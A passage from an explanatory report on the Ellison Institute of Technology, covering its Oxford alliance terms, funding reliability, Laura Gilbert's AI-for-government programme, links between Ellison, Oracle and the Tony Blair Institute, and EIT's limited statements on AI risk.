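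EIT has less control over what scientists publish. It can review papers before submission, remove its own confidential information and delay publication by up to 90 days while it applies for protection such as a patent. It cannot use the confidentiality rule to remove a project's results. The doctoral centre in AI has a separate agreement, under which the university normally owns the students' results. The alliance's stricter terms apply if a student joins an alliance project or EIT leads the student's research.

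### Is EIT "raiding" Oxford?

A senior Oxford academic told Grove "They are raiding us", and said that people were nervous about huge salary offers to researchers, usually in AI, "which is where the profits lie". A campus for 7,000 people could change the local job market. Cherwell put the university's own research staff at 5,000.

The academic was not really an opponent of EIT, though. He thought big offers were good for scientists and that Oxford would be foolish not to embrace Ellison, even if Ellison kept most of the IP, because so little new public money was coming.

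Ono rejected the charge of raiding, arguing that EIT keeps scientists in Britain who might otherwise move abroad and that the university gains new collaborations and shared equipment. He had earlier told Ralph that some scientists joining from Oxford were at or near retirement age, so the institute was extending their careers. His point about retirement does not address the complaint about AI, where a university could lose people with decades of teaching and research ahead of them.

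The backgrounds of the best-known recruits only partly support the complaint. Jason Chin came from the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, and Danilo Rezende and Cheng Zhang joined the AI group from technology companies. Chris Holmes and Cecilia Lindgren, who first directed that group, were Oxford professors, but joint appointments let academics work for both organisations. A fair test would need figures for everyone EIT has hired, including how many gave up their university posts and how many brought new students or funding to Oxford.

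### Is Ellison's money "patient capital"?

The more serious worry is that Ellison might stop paying. Grove reports that he withdrew a $115 million pledge to Harvard University in the mid-2000s. He also ended funding for his own foundation after it had spent tens of millions on infectious disease research. Other wealthy backers have changed course. Arena BioWorks, a research institute, had $500 million of backing from investors including Michael Dell, founder of the computer company Dell. It closed in November 2025, less than two years after it opened.

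Ono said in July 2026 that EIT had "patient capital" from an investor who was "deeply and personally engaged" in its science and strategy. He said this let researchers plan for years or decades without worrying about quarterly results. He preferred to call the money a "strategic investment" rather than philanthropy, and compared EIT to Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the American telephone company AT&T, where work on the transistor and other inventions led to 11 Nobel Prizes.

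"Strategic investment" is a fair description, because EIT is a for-profit company, keeps the IP from its projects with Oxford, and has become the largest shareholder in Oxford Nanopore, a DNA-sequencing company. But investors are expected to stop funding projects that are not working, so the term is less reassuring than Ono seemed to intend.

The evidence that Ellison is a patient funder is mixed. He has supported the institute's Los Angeles branch for about a decade, and construction of the Oxford campus is well under way. The alliance with the university runs for 15 years and renews automatically unless one side gives notice. If a project ends early, EIT must pay for the work already done and for costs that Oxford cannot cancel. But the agreement does not guarantee any project 15 years of funding, and the cuts of 2025 reportedly ended several programmes within about two years of the campus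 announcement. Ono left the Oxford post seven weeks after the interview was published.

Ellison has so far been more patient with the institute than with its individual programmes. His personal engagement helps to explain this, since an owner who follows the science closely may be both more committed to it and quicker to change his mind about it. EIT relies mainly on one man, who turned 82 in August 2026, whereas Bell Labs had a large telephone business behind it. AIR has benefited from his recent choices, but its models and automated laboratories will need years of spending before they can pay for themselves.

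## What has it done on AI in government, and what has it said about AI risk?

EIT ran a programme on AI for government for only a few months in 2025. The programme's head then moved to the Tony Blair Institute (TBI), a policy organisation that Ellison's foundation has funded heavily, and the programme seems to have moved with her. EIT has written about the risks of AI only briefly and in general terms.

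### The AI-for-government programme

Laura Gilbert came to EIT from 10 Downing Street, the prime minister's office, where she had run the data science team since September 2020. In 2023 she also set up the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a group of engineers who build AI tools for public services. She left in January 2025. According to EIT's *Dr Laura Gilbert* page, her job there was to work with TBI on "a program of AI solutions" that would help governments plan and deliver public services.

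In a 2025 speaker biography, the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research organisation, said she headed the programme at EIT and spent one day a week on secondment to TBI and another at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

EIT did not say which tools the team would build, but Gilbert's earlier work gives some idea. In an interview with Rutkowska for Apolitical, a website for public servants, she described Caddy, which the incubator made for the charity Citizens Advice. An adviser types a question into the chat software they already use, Caddy suggests an answer, and a supervisor checks it. Gilbert said advisers using it were 2.5 times more confident in their advice and the rate of resolved cases was 60% higher.

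Another tool was meant to warn family doctors about dangerous combinations of medicines. The doctors did not want it because they already had too many pop-up alerts, so the team offered it to pharmacists, who already review patients' prescriptions. It was being tested at the time of the interview. Gilbert described these tools under her EIT title, but they came from her years in government.

The same is true of most of what she told Parliament on 25 March 2025. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), she mentioned the EIT programme in one sentence while introducing herself, then argued that the government's main problem was a shortage of technical skill. She said that many people in senior digital jobs were not technologists and that she would not hire them. Her incubator gave applicants some data, a problem and four hours to build an app.

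Political support was not enough either. One of the incubator's systems had the backing of the prime minister, the secretary of state and the senior official in charge, and got through its pilot, but it never went into use because the department's own digital team did not want it.

Gilbert was also cautious about the £45 billion that ministers hoped to save by digitising public services. Computer Weekly's *Government needs to fix tech staff hiring process, says Whitehall’s AI boss* traced the figure to the consultancy Bain & Company. Gilbert thought the method was reasonable but the result was a guess. She wanted the government to choose 15 to 25 specific projects and evaluate what each would achieve.

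The EIT programme's own results are much harder to establish. EIT's page about Gilbert lists no publications and names no tool the programme built or government that used one. The programme's best-documented work is the help Gilbert gave DSIT. She told openDemocracy (2026), a British news site, that she had gone back to government on secondment from EIT to help move her old team into the department and hand over to an interim replacement. The secondment lasted four months.

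In August 2025 the podcast Actionable Futurist introduced Gilbert as TBI's Senior Director of AI. *Dr Laura Gilbert*, a page from the London School of Economics, where she is a visiting professor, also calls her head of TBI's "AI for Government program" and describes its work in almost the same words that EIT had used. Cherwell reported that other staff working on AI in government also went to TBI, so the programme seems to have moved there and continued.

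TBI was building up its own technical staff before the move became public. In *Applied AI Engineer*, a job advertisement with a deadline of 29 May 2025, TBI sought someone to build prototypes of AI tools for the public sector. TBI has since set up an in-house "AI Incubator" and hopes to sell its tools to governments, according to Democracy for Sale's *Blair bids to build own AI tools to rival Palantir*. (Palantir is an American data company with large government contracts.) In April 2026 TBI also hired DSIT's head of AI incubation as an engineer, according to DSIT's (2026) list of officials' new jobs.

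EIT has not explained why it gave up the programme. One plausible reason is that TBI already had more than 900 staff and worked in at least 45 countries, so it had many possible users for such tools. EIT was becoming a campus of laboratories, and government was no longer one of its main areas.

EIT's economists still do some policy research. On 5 November 2026 EIT published their report on how Britain could reverse a "downward spiral" linking poor health, slow growth and stretched public finances. The summary in EIT's *EIT economists set out a blueprint* does not mention AI or data, so it gives no sign that the economists have taken over any of Gilbert's work.

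### Why the secondments drew criticism

Britain has rules to stop former civil servants from using their contacts to lobby old colleagues. In March 2026 openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* pointed to a potential loophole, in which an outside organisation hires an official and then lends them back to their old department. The article's opening names TBI as the employer in what appears to be Gilbert's case, but Gilbert said she was seconded from EIT, which fits the title she was using at the time.

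Gilbert had an ordinary reason for returning, since a team that is changing departments benefits from having its founder there. TBI gave the same explanation, and EIT did not respond to openDemocracy. But for four months, Gilbert advised the department that makes AI policy while working for an institute whose owner chairs Oracle, a large government supplier. Oracle had earned £1.1 billion from the British public sector since the start of 2022, according to the procurement analysts Tussell. Outsiders could not easily check whether Gilbert ever discussed Oracle.

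Hers was one of several such arrangements. TBI paid the salary of Tom Westgarth, a policy adviser who spent 11 months in DSIT from November 2024 and worked on the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. Faculty, a British AI company, also lent the department a member of staff. Jim Killock, executive director of the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, told openDemocracy that Britain would not gain control of its own technology by asking TBI and EIT staff to help write policy. The government said it made "no apologies" for bringing in expertise and that the usual ethics rules applied to everyone on secondment.

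### Ellison's case for unified data

Critics were especially worried about data, because Ellison has strong views on what governments should do with it. On 12 February 2025 he spoke by video to Blair at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. *Inside the Tony Blair Institute* (Geoghegan and Bulman, 2025) reported that Ellison warned that artificial superintelligence would arrive sooner than expected. When Blair asked what governments should do about it, Ellison said the first step was to unify all their data so that an AI model could use it.

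Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Larry Ellison wants the U.S. to ‘unify all the national data’*, set out Ellison's argument in more detail. An AI model can use only the data it can reach, and a country's data may be spread across 3,000 databases. If a government put all of its data, including medical records and genomes, in one place, officials could ask the model "whatever question you like". Ellison expected earlier diagnoses, cheaper healthcare and less fraud. He also wanted each country to keep the data in domestic data centres, for privacy.

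Quiroz-Gutierrez objected that one large store of national data would be a very attractive target for hackers. Domestic data centres would not solve this, because hackers can attack them from abroad. Intelligence officials had said two months earlier that hackers linked to the Chinese government had targeted the US Treasury.

Governments can also connect their data through an exchange like Estonia's X-Road, in which separate public services pass each other information in a standard form. Richard Pope, a consultant who gave evidence alongside Gilbert, recommended this approach. Gilbert described a version in which one department asks another a question and gets only a yes or no.

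Suppose a council wants to know whether a family's income is low enough to qualify for help with heating bills. Ellison's system would hold the family's tax, health and benefit records in one database. A model could check the family's income and also look for patterns nobody had thought to ask about, such as which illnesses tend to come before a job loss. With a yes-or-no exchange, the tax office would tell the council only whether the family's income was below the limit.

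The exchange protects privacy better, but it is much less useful for research across millions of records. It also takes time to produce benefits. Pope told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that X-Road created no value until 50 services had joined.

Gilbert's position was between the two. She saw "huge value" but also "huge risks" in linking people's health, tax and welfare records, and she thought it would take a 10-year plan and a clear explanation to the public. She wanted ministers to decide first which problem they were trying to solve. She said the government had spent roughly £250 million on data infrastructure during her four years there, and that much of it had achieved little. Her evidence was far more cautious than Ellison's speech six weeks earlier, so it does not support the idea that EIT's programme simply repeated its owner's views.

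Ellison also has a commercial interest in the question, because Oracle sells databases and cloud computing, and a government that followed his advice would need a lot of both. His advice may still be right, and researchers with nothing to sell also complain about scattered health data. But his interest is a good reason to ask for evidence from someone other than Oracle that one big database has advantages over an exchange.

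### The investigation into TBI

TBI's views on data are close to Ellison's. Two weeks after the Dubai speech, it published a report calling Britain's data infrastructure "fragmented and unfit for purpose". In another paper, it recommended linking data from the National Health Service (NHS), the tax authority and the welfare department, all of which are Oracle customers.

The newsrooms Lighthouse Reports and Democracy for Sale published an investigation of the connection in September 2025. They interviewed 29 current and former TBI staff, most of them anonymously, and obtained government documents through freedom of information requests. Geoghegan and Bulman put the Larry Ellison Foundation's gifts and pledges to TBI since 2021 at £257 million or more, which is about the same as Cherwell's figure of $350 million. For comparison, two other well-known British think tanks had incomes of £4.3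 million in 2023–24.

Former staff described joint retreats and regular calls with Oracle. One former senior adviser called the two organisations "inseparable" on technology policy. Some staff worried that governments would take up Oracle services that were free at first and then find it expensive to leave. Two recalled that sections about risks had started to disappear from their draft reports. Marvin Akuagwuagwu, a former data analyst who gave his name, said that senior colleagues dismissed his concerns about power supplies and cybersecurity in African countries. In August 2024 TBI had found "good reasons" to build new NHS health records on an existing system run by Oracle, while calling the use of a Palantir system "controversial".

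TBI replied that it and Oracle were separate entities and that it did not advocate for the commercial interests of Oracle or any other technology company. It described Ellison as one of many major funders and said that donations were ringfenced and that governments alone chose their suppliers. The reporters did not allege anything illegal.

The similar language on data is fairly weak evidence that Ellison's money changed TBI's policies. A long policy report usually takes more than two weeks to write, so TBI probably did not take its argument from the speech. Blair may have held these views anyway, and donors often choose organisations that already agree with them. The staff accounts are stronger evidence, because they describe changes inside TBI after the large donations began. But they come mainly from unnamed people, some of whom left because they disliked Ellison's influence.

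These findings are about TBI, and only one directly involves EIT. The government documents show that Blair encouraged Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, to meet EIT. Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin, in *Larry Ellison's £257m bet on Tony Blair*, also reported that a former director of TBI's digital government unit had joined DSIT as a special adviser that month. EIT kept its political contacts after Gilbert left. The Times (2025) reported in October that Ellison and his senior leadership had been working closely with Blair, ministers and officials.

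### What EIT has said about AI risk

EIT's own statements on AI risk are short. The table compares two of them with Gilbert's interview, which is more specific but was about government tools.

| Statement | Risk named | Rule | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Responsible AI", in the 2025 research sheet for doctoral students | None | None | None |
| Scientists "closely involved" in automated research, on the AIR page in late 2026 | None | A general promise | None |
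| Gilbert's interview with Rutkowska | Bias and job losses | Checks for every tool | The people who build it |

In the research sheet, the Ellison Institute of Technology described its work as "grounded in responsible AI" without saying whether it meant fairness, privacy, safety or clear accountability. Each calls for different checks. A model that learns from patients' records might reveal private information or work badly for some ethnic groups, while a model that designs enzymes has neither problem but might suggest something toxic.

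The sheet is more useful on research. EIT wanted models that scientists could interpret, and planned to make AI more reliable by modelling causes and uncertainty. The work on uncertainty, which AIR's current projects leave out, could have practical safety benefits. If a model gives certain proteins a 90% chance of being stable, and about 90% of them turn out to be stable, scientists know how far to trust its predictions. They can also spend more time checking designs for which the predictions are uncertain. None of the sheet's five research headings covers alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) or testing models for dangerous abilities. Alignment would matter most for the AI agents on the list, which were meant to plan and reason.

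The closest the Ellison Institute of Technology (EIT) comes to a rule is its promise to keep scientists involved in automated research. This could mean that a scientist approves every batch of experiments before the robots start, or that a scientist sets a goal and reads the results days later, after the software has chosen several batches alone. The second arrangement is faster but gives people fewer chances to notice a dangerous or pointless experiment. EIT presents the promise as part of doing good research and does not connect it to any particular danger.

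When the Ellison Institute of Technology announced in August 2025 that AI and robotics would be one of its main areas, it quoted its leaders Ono, Bell and Ellison, and none of them mentioned safe or ethical AI.

Gilbert had a much clearer view of what could go wrong. She told Rutkowska that most unethical AI is an accident, caused by people who do not understand their data. For example, a passport system might reject photographs of black women twice as often as everyone else's, though nobody intended it. She recommended hiring experts, measuring bias in the results, and letting outsiders try to make the system fail. She also said that AI should not make decisions for people, and admitted that some people would lose their jobs because of it. One of her team's first tools was meant to replace the analysts who read responses to government consultations.

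Her view that harm mostly comes from a lack of skill fits passport checks fairly well but biology less well, because a skilled person could use a well-made tool to cause harm on purpose. EIT's Generative Biology Institute is planning the kind of model that finds DNA sequences for useful functions, and such a model might also find sequences for harmful ones. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences, but a new design might do the same harm with a quite different sequence. A laboratory could reduce this risk by limiting who can use its models and having specialists review designs before anyone makes the DNA.

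No such policy appears among the headlines on EIT's news page, and none published between August 2025 and November 2026 is about AI safety, AI governance or biosecurity. Headlines reveal little about a laboratory's internal rules, and British law already requires laboratories to assess the risks of genetically modified organisms. But rules for EIT's own scientists would not be enough for the LifeAI Platform, which EIT wants to open to outsiders. EIT would have to decide whose requests to accept and which experiments to refuse, and its description of the platform sets no conditions on either.
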